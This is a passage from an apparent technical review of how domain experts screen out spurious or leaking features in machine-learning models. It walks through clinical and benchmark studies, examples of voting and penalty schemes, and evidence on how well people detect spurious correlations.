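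Cohen and colleagues did not report results for a model built without the screen. Such a model would probably have scored higher on the same records, because hematin identifies patients whom doctors are already treating. But hematin would not help identify undiagnosed patients, who have never received the drug. So if measured accuracy falls after an expert removes a leak, that is not evidence against removing it.

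### Several experts and disputed features

With more than one reviewer, a project needs a rule for combining their answers. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates are spurious, and that each of three reviewers rejects 70% of the spurious features and 10% of the sound ones, independently of the others. These rates are invented, but they show how much depends on the rule:

| Rule for deleting a feature | Spurious features deleted (of 20) | Sound features deleted (of 80) |
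|---|---|---|
| One reviewer works alone and objects | 14 | 8 |
| At least one of three objects | 19 or 20 | 22 |
| At least two of three object | 16 | 2 |
| All three object | 7 | 0 |

A majority vote does better than a single reviewer on both counts. The advantage shrinks if the reviewers trained in the same place and share blind spots, because their errors are no longer independent.

A vote also works badly when only one reviewer knows a relevant fact. If one of three physicians knows that a colleague prescribes cimetidine for porphyria and the other two don't, the majority will keep the leaking feature. Reviewers should give a reason with each rejection so that someone can check it. Many disputes are about when staff enter a value or why they order a test, and a database manager or a nurse may be able to settle them.

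Experts will still disagree about some features, usually about whether a real link between a feature and the outcome will last. The team can then train the model with and without the feature and compare the two versions on data from another setting. If the team has no such data, it can keep the feature and limit its weight.

### Whether the expert sees the link with the outcome

In the pneumonia project, a reviewer who saw only names and definitions would have approved "history of asthma", because only the direction of its link to the outcome was suspicious. Hiding the outcome from experts removes their best clue in such cases.

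There are still two arguments for hiding the outcomes from the expert. First, an expert who sees them is fitting the feature list to the data, as an algorithm would, which is why the standards for clinical prediction rules advise against looking. Second, people can find a reason for almost any pattern.

*Towards interpretable machine learning models for diagnosis aid* (Itani, Rossignol and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how easy it is to find such reasons. The researchers wanted to tell children with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from other children, using four facts about each child and the activity of 116 brain regions. An algorithm picked gender and seven regions and built a decision tree, which an expert then examined. All but one of the regions in the tree belonged to a single brain circuit. The researchers suspected that the exception, a region of the right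 temporal lobe, was a proxy for a region in the circuit. But a few paragraphs earlier, they had cited research in support of the temporal region too.

The expert then narrowed the 120 candidates to gender and 26 regions. The second tree was shorter and classified 30 of 41 test children correctly, or 73.2%. Since 29 of the 41 had ADHD, giving every child that diagnosis would have been correct 70.7% of the time. Itani and colleagues give no test accuracy for the first tree, so the effect of the expert's revision on accuracy is unknown.

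Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) studied interactive feature selection for text classifiers and found consistent problems with generalisation. They warn that rapid iterations can make a model worse if users keep making local changes without considering the model as a whole.

One compromise is to show the information in two steps. The expert first records a judgement of each feature based on its definition and origin. The expert then sees the direction and size of the feature's link to the outcome, calculated on records that will not be used for testing, and logs any change of mind with a reason. This order preserves at least one judgement that the data could not have influenced.

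### Deleting a feature or lowering its weight

Deletion is simple to carry out and easy to audit. But it treats a mild doubt in the same way as a certainty. The alternative is to let the model use a doubtful feature at a price. In a linear model, for example, training can minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + Σⱼ λⱼwⱼ²

The first sum is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. The more the expert doubts feature j, the larger its penalty λⱼ. A penalty of zero puts no restriction on the feature's weight, and an infinite penalty removes the feature from the model.

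If the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale with variance 1, the result is easy to state. With n training records, a feature that would otherwise have the weight bⱼ receives

wⱼ = bⱼ / (1 + λⱼ/n)

A penalty of 1,000 halves the weight when there are 1,000 records but reduces it by only 1% when there are 100,000, so a fixed penalty has less effect as data accumulate. This is sensible if the concern is a chance correlation, which more data would expose. It is wrong for a spurious feature, because more records from the same hospital only repeat the misleading link. To keep the effect constant, a designer has to raise the penalty in proportion to the number of records.

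Whether to delete a doubtful feature or reduce its weight depends on the reason for the doubt. A feature that leaks the outcome should be deleted, however small its weight. A reduced weight suits a feature that carries real information unreliably, such as the noisy laboratory value in Zuo and Wang's example.

A feature may also be useful for some patients and misleading for others. Correia and Lécué (2019), in *Human-in-the-Loop Feature Selection*, asked experts to mark the most relevant variables on a few examples and trained a system to select variables separately for each new case. They report better accuracy on a real-world risk classification task. However, this approach doesn't produce a single list of accepted features that a committee could approve.

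### Eleven laboratory tests instead of 42

Roe, Jawa and colleagues (2020), in *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge*, compared models before and after experts reduced the list of candidate features. They used 7,777 intensive-care admissions from one Boston hospital, selected as a case study of severe asthma, and predicted which patients would die in hospital. The full model used 42 laboratory tests. Each test supplied five statistics for each of 48 hours, which made 240 inputs per test and 10,080 in total.

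Three clinicians among the paper's co-authors reviewed 753 sequences, each with a laboratory result before and after a prescription or procedure, rather than judging the tests directly. They asked first whether the treatment could conceivably affect the test result, and then whether the combination was relevant to asthma. They kept 82 sequences, which included 11 of the tests. The paper gives no rule for resolving disagreements between the three.

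The clinicians' choices differed sharply from a statistical ranking. They accepted three of the ten prescription sequences most strongly linked to death and none of the top ten procedure sequences.

The table shows the AUROC of models trained on laboratory results alone. For the statistical selections, Roe and colleagues ranked the tests by their association with death or by their weights in a fitted model.

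| Laboratory tests in the model | Inputs | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 10,080 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Top 16 by statistical ranking | 3,840 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 11 from the clinicians' review | 2,640 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Top 8 by statistical ranking | 1,920 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Removing almost three-quarters of the inputs thus reduced performance by at most 0.01, which is within the sampling error for a test set of 1,555 patients. The number of inputs with a non-zero weight fell from 1,058 to 614 in logistic regression and from 732 to 431 in gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. When demographic data and clinical events were added, however, the gradient boosting model with the tests the clinicians selected used more inputs than the full model (468 compared with 374).

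The clinicians' 11 tests also did slightly better than the 16 that ranked highest, which is some evidence that the clinicians contributed knowledge the rankings lacked. Their lead was largest for logistic regression, at 0.04, but there the tests were ranked one by one, without accounting for overlap, so a better selection algorithm might have matched the clinicians. For the other two models, the tests were ranked by their weights in a model fitted to all of them together, and the clinicians' lead was only 0.01 to 0.02.

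Roe and colleagues wanted expert knowledge to steer models away from spurious correlations. Their results show that most of the tests could be dropped, but not that the screen removed spurious correlations. The clinicians judged the tests' relevance to asthma, and a relevant test can still have an unstable link to death. The patients used for evaluation also all came from the same hospital as the training data, where a spurious feature would still have helped predict death.

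### When a language model proposes the features

Large language models can also propose features, such as formulas that combine existing columns or questions to ask of a text. Balek et al. (2025), in *LLM-Based Feature Generation from Text for Interpretable Machine Learning*, found that such features predicted about as well as the output of SciBERT, a model that converts scientific text into long lists of numbers. The proposed features were far fewer, and people could read them. Human users considered most of them relevant, but that again doesn't show whether their links to the outcome would hold elsewhere.

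A language model can propose features faster than anyone can review them. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning*, Li, Bansal and colleagues (2026) therefore separate proposing features from selecting them, and ask a person for help only in some rounds. In each round, the language model proposes 15 new formulas for features. One formula, used to predict airline passengers' satisfaction, multiplied their ratings of the wifi, the cleanliness and the ease of booking.

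A second model, trained on the results of earlier rounds, estimates for each formula how much it would help (μ) and how uncertain that estimate is (σ). It then calculates a range for the benefit:

upper limit = μ + √β·σ, lower limit = μ − √β·σ

β grows with the number of candidates and rounds. Candidate a is the formula with the highest upper limit, and candidate b has the second highest. The system asks a person to choose between them only if two conditions hold:

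- The upper limit of b is above the lower limit of a, so that b might be better.
- √β(σₐ + σ_b) is at least γ, the cost of asking, which Li and colleagues set at 4.

In an invented example with √β = 3.5, a has μ = 2 and σ = 0.8, so its lower limit is −0.8, and b has μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.6, so its upper limit is 3.6. The ranges overlap, and 3.5 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 4.9 exceeds the cost, so the system asks the expert. Later, when the uncertainties have fallen to 0.3 and 0.2, the ranges still overlap, but 3.5 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.75 is below the cost, so the system decides alone.

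The system treats the person's answer as evidence, not as the final decision. It updates its estimates and picks the candidate that now has the higher upper limit. It adds the new column to the data only if a test on validation records shows a benefit.

Most of the reported results involve no people. In the tests on 13 classification datasets, GPT-4o, the language model that proposed the formulas, also acted as the expert. It received a list of the columns that mattered most in a first model and instructions to favour features that used them. Much of its advice therefore came from the same data as the model. Its preferences raised the average AUROC across the datasets from 0.853 to 0.855 for a neural network and from 0.874 to 0.877 for a tree-based model.

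Li and colleagues also ran a study with 31 people who had a background in machine learning. Those who used the method obtained better features (p = 0.011), finished sooner and reported less mental effort than those who had to direct the language model themselves. The study had no group in which the algorithm worked without a person, so it can't show what the human answers added. The participants were not specialists in air travel and learned which columns mattered from a statistical summary.

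A more basic limitation of the method as an expert screen is that a spurious feature would pass it. The criterion is which feature will improve the score, and the validation records come from the same dataset as the training records.

### An investor's questions about founders

In *Rule Forest* (Griffin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an investor contributed to a list that a language model had written. The task was to predict from short profiles which start-up founders would build companies that passed $500 million in funding or sale value, as only 1.9% do.

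The language model read 20 founder profiles at a time, each marked as successful or unsuccessful, and wrote ten yes/no questions that might separate the two groups. Twenty-five repetitions gave 240 usable questions. Comparing their wording reduced these to 62, so about three-quarters were near-repeats. Griffin and colleagues removed 12 weak questions using 491 founders they had set aside, and the language model answered the rest for 8,204 others. A second filter dropped questions whose answers nearly matched those to another question. The final scorecard typically had eight questions of equal weight, in the manner of Dawes, and flagged founders with at least six positive answers.

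The main results used GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-5.2, a more powerful model, replaced it, the list contained far fewer distinct questions and the scorecard's overall score fell by half. Experts could not have fixed that list by deleting questions, because it lacked variety.

For the second version, a partner at a venture capital firm wrote eight questions, which replaced eight of the model's. One was whether the founder had sold an earlier start-up for over $50 million.

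| | Language model's questions only | With eight from the investor |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.103 | 0.164 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 0.080 | 0.064 |
| Founders flagged, approximately | 120 | 60 |
| Successful founders among them, approximately | 13 | 10 |
| Minimum share of founders on whom two questions must differ | 15% | 1% |
| Questions left after the second filter | 21–24 | 47–49 |

Precision rose by 0.061, but the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.007 to +0.135, so the data are compatible with no gain. The second version also flagged half as many founders, and a shorter list often has higher precision because it keeps only the strongest candidates. Griffin and colleagues do not compare the two scorecards on lists of equal length.

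The second version also differed in using a looser duplicate filter. This was reasonable because three of the investor's questions had a positive answer for only 1–4% of founders, and the original 15% rule can wrongly treat such questions as duplicates. For example, if one question is true of 3% of founders and another of 10%, the answers can differ for at most 13%, so the rule counts them as duplicates even if no founder meets both conditions. But the looser filter also left the second version with about twice as many questions to choose from.

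In separate tests on the model's own questions, changing the filter rule from 15% to 20% lowered the F₀.₅ score, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight, from 0.097 to 0.059. The investor's version raised the score from 0.097 to 0.125. The choice of filter rule can therefore matter as much as the expert's apparent contribution. Testing a scorecard with the 1% rule and no investor questions would have separated the two effects, but Griffin and colleagues do not report one.

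The experiment also tests adding expert features. The investor supplied new questions, and the paper does not report that anyone judged the eight that were dropped to be misleading. The model's list included a question about whether the founder is based in California, which an expert might well strike out for a fund that invests elsewhere. Griffin and colleagues mention that such criteria could be removed by hand, but they did not test this. To measure the effect of deletion, they would have had to keep the candidate questions and the filter the same, let the investor only strike questions out, and compare the scorecards with and without the deletions on founders from another region or period.

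## Whether models with screened features do better in new settings

Expert screens are mainly meant to keep a model accurate in new settings, so out-of-domain accuracy matters most. Models restricted to the causes of the outcome have mostly been less accurate out of domain than models with every feature. Removing patterns that clinicians dispute has brought some gains, but the best-measured gain is very small.

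### Sixteen tasks, with features sorted by cause

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared causal and unrestricted models on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset divides naturally into settings. In the diabetes task, for example, the settings are racial groups, and the models have to predict who has diabetes in a group absent from the training data.

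Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task using published research, information from government institutions and the advice of a medical practitioner:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them. For diabetes, these are sex, education, marital status and former smoking.
- Arguably causal features include all of the above, plus any that plausibly affect the outcome or that affect it and may also be affected by it. Obesity, diet and exercise belong here, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis.
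- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure and heart disease, and the cost of treatment encourages people to get health insurance.

The sets differ greatly in size:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
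| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each set, they trained tree ensembles, several kinds of neural network and algorithms designed to withstand distribution shift, with 50 rounds of tuning per method. They picked the final version of each by its accuracy on held-out cases from the training setting, which is usually the only setting a developer has data from. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

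Models with all features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, both in-domain and out-of-domain, within the margin of error. Models with arguably causal features did at least as well as models with only causal features in every case. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

The size of the advantage varied. On diabetes, the chart of out-of-domain accuracy spans only about one percentage point, around 83%, even though it includes a model that always guesses the same answer. On income, the chart spans about 60% to 80%. Plain accuracy separates models poorly when one answer is much more common than the other, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the analysis with balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative cases equal weight, and got the same result.

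Restricting models to causal features also did not generally reduce the accuracy they lost in the move to a new setting. The drop was significantly smaller for the models with all features in seven tasks. The causal models had a clear advantage only on hospital mortality, where they predicted the majority answer. In 15 tasks, the drop for models with arguably causal features was indistinguishable from the drop for models with all features.

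Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better in-domain than a constant guess, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out-of-domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks. The worked example with one missing cause shows the same pattern. X by itself has no correlation with the outcome, but adding it to a model that includes C₂ lowers the error.

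Nastl and Hardt also tested whether their results were due to how they had sorted the features. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and drew 500 random subsets for each task, which took another 468,000 models. The full set did worse than a smaller one in only one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. In that task, models did better out-of-domain without the feature that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding. The skill clearly affects whether the pupil answers correctly, so a causal screen would have kept the one feature whose removal helped. Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for this. Even with 500 random subsets per task, the check is limited, because a subset that omits one harmful feature may also omit several useful ones.

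Software did no better at finding the causes. Three algorithms that try to infer causes from data rarely returned any. One did so in one of six tasks, another in four of 14, and the third in one of 14. On the eight tasks with enough training settings, five training methods meant to favour stable relationships never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

### Why the causal models lost

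Nastl and Hardt think the assumptions of the minimax argument for causal models rarely hold in data of this kind, though they do not claim to have refuted the argument. In their simulations, as in earlier work, causal features give the best accuracy in a new setting only when the shift is strong. They argue that advocates of causal methods should now produce real datasets on which these methods perform best.

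Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the features and the outcome. Write φ for what a model extracts from its features, Y for the outcome, E for the setting, and I for the amount of information that one variable carries about another. These quantities obey an identity:

I(φ; Y) = I(φ; Y | E) + I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)

The first term on the right is the information about the outcome within each setting. Methods that search for stable relationships try to remove traces of the setting from φ. This reduces the last term, which helps, but it can also reduce the middle term, and the model may then predict less well overall. For example, each American state has its own rules on who may receive food stamps, so a feature correlated with the state helps to predict who receives them. In experiments on real and simulated data, Reddy and colleagues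 found that models which learned more setting-specific relationships tended to be more accurate in both old and new settings. This is a correlation, but it conflicts with the advice to keep only relationships that hold in every setting.

Salaudeen and colleagues raised a different objection in 2025. According to Zuo and Wang, they argued that many benchmarks favour unrestricted models because the shifts in those benchmarks leave spurious links intact. Both accounts may be right about different tasks, but the first is a reason to keep proxies in a new setting, while the second is a reason to delete them if their links break there. Results from the 16 tasks cannot establish how often each situation arises outside benchmarks.

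The test was also harsher than a normal expert screen. It cut one list of 7,491 features to five, whereas a physician would strike out only a few suspect items. The arguably causal sets are closer to real practice because they omit four features or fewer in seven tasks, and only one for sepsis. These smaller cuts brought no gain either. But the study sorted features by causal role and did not list those whose link to the outcome experts expected to fail in a new setting.

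In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) got a similar result from intensive-care records, using an algorithm to select the variables. They trained a model on patients aged 75 or younger and tested it on older ones. For each of six outcomes, the algorithm kept 17 to 27 of the 39 variables. The reduced model matched or beat general methods for handling shift in most comparisons, but a version with all 39 variables did better still. Splitting the patients by admission date led to similar conclusions. The selection was not purely causal, because one of the "causes" the algorithm found for acute kidney injury was creatinine, the blood value that doctors use to diagnose it.

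### Clinicians' ratings compared with the data

In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) asked clinicians to judge patterns that a model had already found, without showing them the outcomes.

The data came from 24,508 admissions to intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008, with 17 variables for each patient and death in hospital as the outcome. The method has four steps:

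1. An algorithm grows many small decision trees and turns each path through a tree into a rule, such as "older than 75, with systolic blood pressure below 80 and a coma score below 10". A regression then keeps the rules that help prediction, here 126 out of about 2,000.
2. Clinicians see the patients whom each rule describes next to the whole sample, and rate their risk of death on a five-point scale from much lower to much higher.
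3. The researchers rank the rules twice, by the average rating and by the patients' actual mortality. The difference between the two ranks measures the disagreement.
4. They retrain the model with the most disputed rules removed, or with a penalty that grows with the disagreement.

Fifteen clinicians took 41 minutes on average to rate all 126 rules, which is far less work than reviewing thousands of cases. The number of rules can grow, though. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* describes a similar system in which 40 features from four vital signs produced 389 rules even after automatic selection.

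The largest disagreements exposed two faults in the data. One concerned the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. Staff cannot assess this in a patient with a breathing tube, and the database gave such patients the lowest possible score. These patients therefore looked close to death to clinicians, but their mortality was 19%, compared with 28% among patients with a low score and no tube.

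The other fault was in the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the inhaled air. This ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the dataset used the average, 332.6, in its place. Of the patients with a missing value, 94% had no breathing tube, while 60% of those with a measured value had one. Among patients with a ratio above 337, which should be a good sign, mortality was 4.6% without a tube and 13% with one. The model and the clinicians both treated the ratio as the most important variable, but the model had learned to use it as a proxy for the breathing tube, which nobody had included as a variable.

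The clinicians overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise stable, and underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin levels. Removing the rules they disputed therefore also removes some correct ones.

Gennatas and colleagues trained on 70% of these admissions and tested on three groups: the remaining 30%, the same admissions after the database's maintainers had rebuilt its tables, and new patients from 2008 to 2012, after the hospital had changed its record software. Removing disputed rules always lowered the AUROC on the original data, but removing the most disputed ones raised it on the rebuilt data and the later patients. Performance fell again when only the 53 least disputed rules were left. When trained on 6,400 patients, a model limited to rules with little disagreement had a significantly higher AUROC on the newer data than a model with all the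 rules (p = 0.001).

A developer can't tune such a screen on data from the training hospital. If the validation patients share all the misleading patterns of the training patients, the best score comes from ignoring the clinicians. Gennatas and colleagues stress that choosing how many rules to remove requires outcomes from a separate setting, ideally another institution, but all of their own patients came from a single hospital.

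### The same method in a second hospital

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) included a second hospital. Its model predicts whether a child in intensive care will have the breathing tube removed successfully within about 12 hours. The data cover 1,436 intubations in two children's units of one health system. Twelve attending physicians, seven trainee specialists, four nurses and two respiratory therapists rated 46 rules, taking a median of 20 minutes.

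This version divides the difference in ranks by the standard deviation of the experts' ratings, so a given difference counts for more when the experts agree with one another. One rule's ranks differed by 42 places and its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.65, for a score of about 65. Another rule's ranks differed by only nine places, but it scored 31 because the experts agreed more closely (a standard deviation of 0.29).

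| Disputed rules removed | AUROC, held-out patients of the training unit | AUROC, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| 1 | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| 3 | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 5 | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| 7 | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| 11 | 0.808 | 0.796 |

Removing rules lowered performance slightly in the training unit and raised it slightly in the second hospital. With three rules removed, the gain there was 0.007 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.013), which Digitale and colleagues consider too small to matter clinically. They had no third dataset for choosing the number of rules, so picking the best row of the table overstates the method's benefit.

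Most of the gain came from a single rule. It described children who had had the tube for only 12 hours, were less sedated than average and had not been ruled out for a breathing test. In the training data, none of these children had the tube successfully removed 12 hours later. The experts expected them to do well, ranking them 43rd of 46, where 46 is the best chance. The success rate was about 20% among held-out patients from the same unit and 40% in the second hospital. The experts were right to distrust the pattern, but possibly for a poor reason. Digitale and colleagues suspect that some experts took "12 hours" to mean that doctors already considered the child ready. The rule also did badly on new patients from the same unit, so it was at least partly a chance pattern in the training data.

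### Guiding a model without deleting features

An alternative to deletion is to let causal knowledge influence which features a system builds or uses, and to leave the rest available. Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, applied this idea to software that invents features by combining existing columns. An algorithm first infers a rough causal map from the data and sorts the columns into direct causes, indirect causes and others. Three learning agents then choose a group of columns, an operation such as division, and if necessary a second group to combine with the first. Their reward for each step is

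reward = gain in validation score × (1 + αΨ) + bonus for variety − penalty for complexity

Ψ is higher when the new features draw on direct causes, and α sets how much this counts. Columns with no apparent causal role get a smaller bonus, but the system can still use them.

Malarkkan and colleagues report that their method scored best on 14 of 15 datasets, often by a narrow margin. On white wine quality, it scored 0.751, compared with 0.689 for the best competitor, and replacing its causal groups with groups based on correlation lowered the score by 8%. When they artificially disturbed the test data, its performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest competing systems. They designed these disturbances to leave the causal mechanisms intact, which suits a causal method.

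Their tests on census data are more informative because the shifts are real. They trained models on data from California and tested them on Texas and Ohio, or trained them on data from 2014 and tested them on 2018. The causally guided system kept between 91% and 95% of its original performance. In two of the three tests, a similar system without causal guidance did worse than a model with no invented features. Pipelines that generate candidate features by correlation can therefore add features that hurt performance in a new setting, and a screen might remove them. However, no expert took part in these experiments, and the causal map relies on the assumption that there are no hidden confounders.

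Zuo and Wang tested their alternative, which chooses features separately for each setting, in two applications. The first predicts hourly bike rentals in Washington from temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind speed, treating each of 730 days as a setting. The second predicts the logarithm of people's income from 590 columns of census data, treating each American state as a setting. The figures are mean squared errors in settings held out from training.

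| Method | Bike rentals | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on all features | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Only features with a provably stable link | 47.44 | not tested |
| Features chosen for each setting | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Every weight adjusted to each setting | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

Requiring a stable link was the worst choice for bike rentals. No set of weather variables passed the test, so the method just predicted the average. Choosing features by setting reduced the error by 3.7% for bike rentals and 0.4% for income, but the income gain is small compared with the variation between groups of states.

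Adjusting every weight was even more accurate in both applications, but it is riskier. When Zuo and Wang described each state by a fixed set of summary statistics instead of a learned one, the fully adjustable model had an error of 24.11 in Alaska, which looked unlike any training state. Ordinary regression had an error of 0.78 there, and the method that only chooses features had an error of 0.89. Adding eight irrelevant features in a simulation also raised the adjustable model's error from 1.81 to 3.02, but raised the feature-choosing method's error only from 2.11 to 2.15.

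### When a deletion helps

These studies differ most clearly in the type of shift. If two settings differ only in how common each combination of feature values is, people with the same values have the same chance of the outcome in both. The best possible prediction for each combination is then also the same, and deleting a feature can only discard information. Nastl and Hardt suggest this is one reason full models did so well on their tasks.

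In the rebuilt intensive-care database, only the recorded values had changed, while the patients, their illnesses and their deaths were the same. Rules that depended on how the old database stored a value lost their meaning, but rules about physiology did not. When Gennatas and colleagues both trained and tested on the newer data, limiting the rules brought no benefit. Nastl and Hardt themselves say causal methods may prove useful when a hospital changes its information system, or for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, where the asthma pattern would reverse.

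Sample size explains only part of the advantage of screening. On the newer intensive-care data, models limited to undisputed rules reached their best performance with about 400 training patients, while models with all the rules needed about 800, so clinicians' knowledge replaced some of the data. But the models limited to undisputed rules still did better with 6,400 training patients, which suggests that the disputed rules reflected faults in the records and not only chance.

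Benchmarks of this sort are a poor way to measure the value of deleting a leak. One algorithm that Nastl and Hardt tested classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result. All the settings in that task come from the same census survey, so the column is as helpful in a new setting as in the old one. It would be much less helpful to an agency predicting who will lose a job next year, because the weeks that reveal the job loss have not happened yet. Nastl and Hardt conclude that for datasets like theirs, one might as well train the best possible model on all available features, but that advice does not extend to leaks.

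## How well people recognise a spurious feature

The studies of new settings compared models with and without certain features, but most did not measure how often the people who chose which features to delete were right. An expert can be treated as a diagnostic test for spurious features, with a sensitivity and a false-positive rate.

### The expert as an imperfect test

Suppose a pipeline produces 200 candidate features, 20 of them spurious, and an expert rejects 80% of the spurious features and 15% of the sound ones. These rates are invented, but they describe a fairly good expert. The expert deletes 16 of the 20 spurious features and 27 of the 180 sound ones. Only 16 of the 43 deletions (37%) are correct, and four spurious features stay in the model.

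If p is the share of candidates that are spurious, s the share of those that the expert rejects, and f the share of sound features that the expert rejects, then

share of deletions that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Most of the deletions are wrong because sound features outnumber spurious ones by nine to one. Catching all 20 spurious features would raise the share of correct deletions to only 43%. Halving the rate at which the expert rejects sound features, to 7.5%, would raise it to 54%.

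The balance changes if the expert sees only a shortlist. Software could flag features whose link to the outcome differs between hospitals or years. Suppose it flags 35 features, including 15 of the 20 spurious ones, and the expert's error rates stay the same.

| | Full list of 200 | Shortlist of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious features the expert sees | 20 | 15 |
| Spurious features deleted | 16 | 12 |
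| Sound features deleted | 27 | 3 |
| Share of deletions that are right | 37% | 80% |
| Spurious features left in the model | 4 | 8 |

Reviewing the full list removes four more spurious features, but also 24 more sound ones. This is worthwhile only if keeping a spurious feature does more than six times as much harm as deleting a sound one. That may well be true of a leak, but probably not of a weak and slightly unstable predictor.

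The shortlist column is also somewhat optimistic. Sound features end up on a shortlist because something about them looks odd, so an expert may reject more of them. If the expert rejected 40% of the 20 sound features on the shortlist instead of 15%, eight of the 20 deletions would be wrong.

### Warned and unwarned reviewers

To measure how well people detect a spurious feature, researchers need to know that a model relies on one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made sure of this by planting the feature themselves in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In one version, the model had to sort children into five age groups from hand X-rays, and the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image from the pre-puberty group. In other versions, they added a striped pattern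 or blurred the background.

They then checked that the model had learned to rely on the planted signal by adding it to images that the model had placed in other groups. They counted the model as spurious if it moved more than 85% of these images to the group with the planted signal. To count as sound, a model had to move fewer than 10% for every signal and group.

The researchers tested three types of explanation:

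- Feature attribution produces a heat map of the pixels that mattered for a prediction.
- Concept activation scores how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that the user defines with example images.
- Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

The heat maps were compared using an index of visual similarity, with 0.2–0.4 read as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On hand X-rays with the tag, the maps of spurious models had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that marked only the tag. But the maps of sound models, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, one method's maps matched the tag slightly better for sound models (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). A heat map that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

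On X-rays without the tag, the maps of spurious and sound models were only weakly similar for three of the four methods (0.35 to 0.39). But a reviewer with only one model has no sound version to compare it with, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues then ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

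| Explanation shown | Sound model, unwarned | Sound model, warned | Spurious model, unwarned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No unwarned group rejected the spurious model, though explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Among the warned groups, only those shown concept scores rejected it.

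Even that success may be due more to suspicion than to better judgement. With concept scores, the warning also lowered the sound model's rating by one point, so the gap between the two models stayed the same. A reviewer who only becomes stricter deletes more spurious features but also more sound ones. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether that happened here.

Reviewers can find a spurious signal more easily when they already suspect it, because they have to know what to look for when they use any of the three explanation methods. A heat map can reveal a tag only if someone runs it on a tagged image and for the group that the tag predicts. Concept scores can reveal the tag only if someone collects tagged images and tests the tag as a concept, since the scores for wrist or finger bones look normal in a spurious model. A ranking of training images is useful only if the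 reviewer starts from a tagged image and notices that the top results are tagged too. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers tested for it directly.

Having experts screen a list of named columns avoids part of this problem, because they don't have to imagine the spurious feature. But they may still not know why to distrust it. In the porphyria project, cimetidine was on the list but looked like an ordinary stomach drug. Seeing a feature's weight may not be enough either. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices in which users struggled to find a linear model's mistakes even when they could see its coefficients.

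A team that wants a screen to catch unexpected spurious features has to list what it suspects before it looks at explanations. It can ask the people who collect the data which scanners, forms or ordering habits differ between patients, and then test each one.

A project team could also test its own experts by adding 20 columns that it knows to be spurious, such as values entered after the outcome, and counting how many an expert rejects. If the expert rejects 16, the 95% interval for the true rejection rate runs from about 58% to 92%. The estimate covers only the kinds of spurious feature that the team planted.

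### Features that experts cannot read

Experts also need features in a form they understand. Surgeons, for example, think in terms of organs rather than the pixels an image model works with. In *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2025) measured how well software produces features that experts find meaningful. They worked with specialists in cosmology, psychology and medicine to assemble six datasets and define what counts as a meaningful group of pixels, words or measurements in each.

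Where the data include marked regions, such as the organs in images of gallbladder surgery, the score for a group is its overlap with the best-matching region:

score = size of the shared area / size of the combined area

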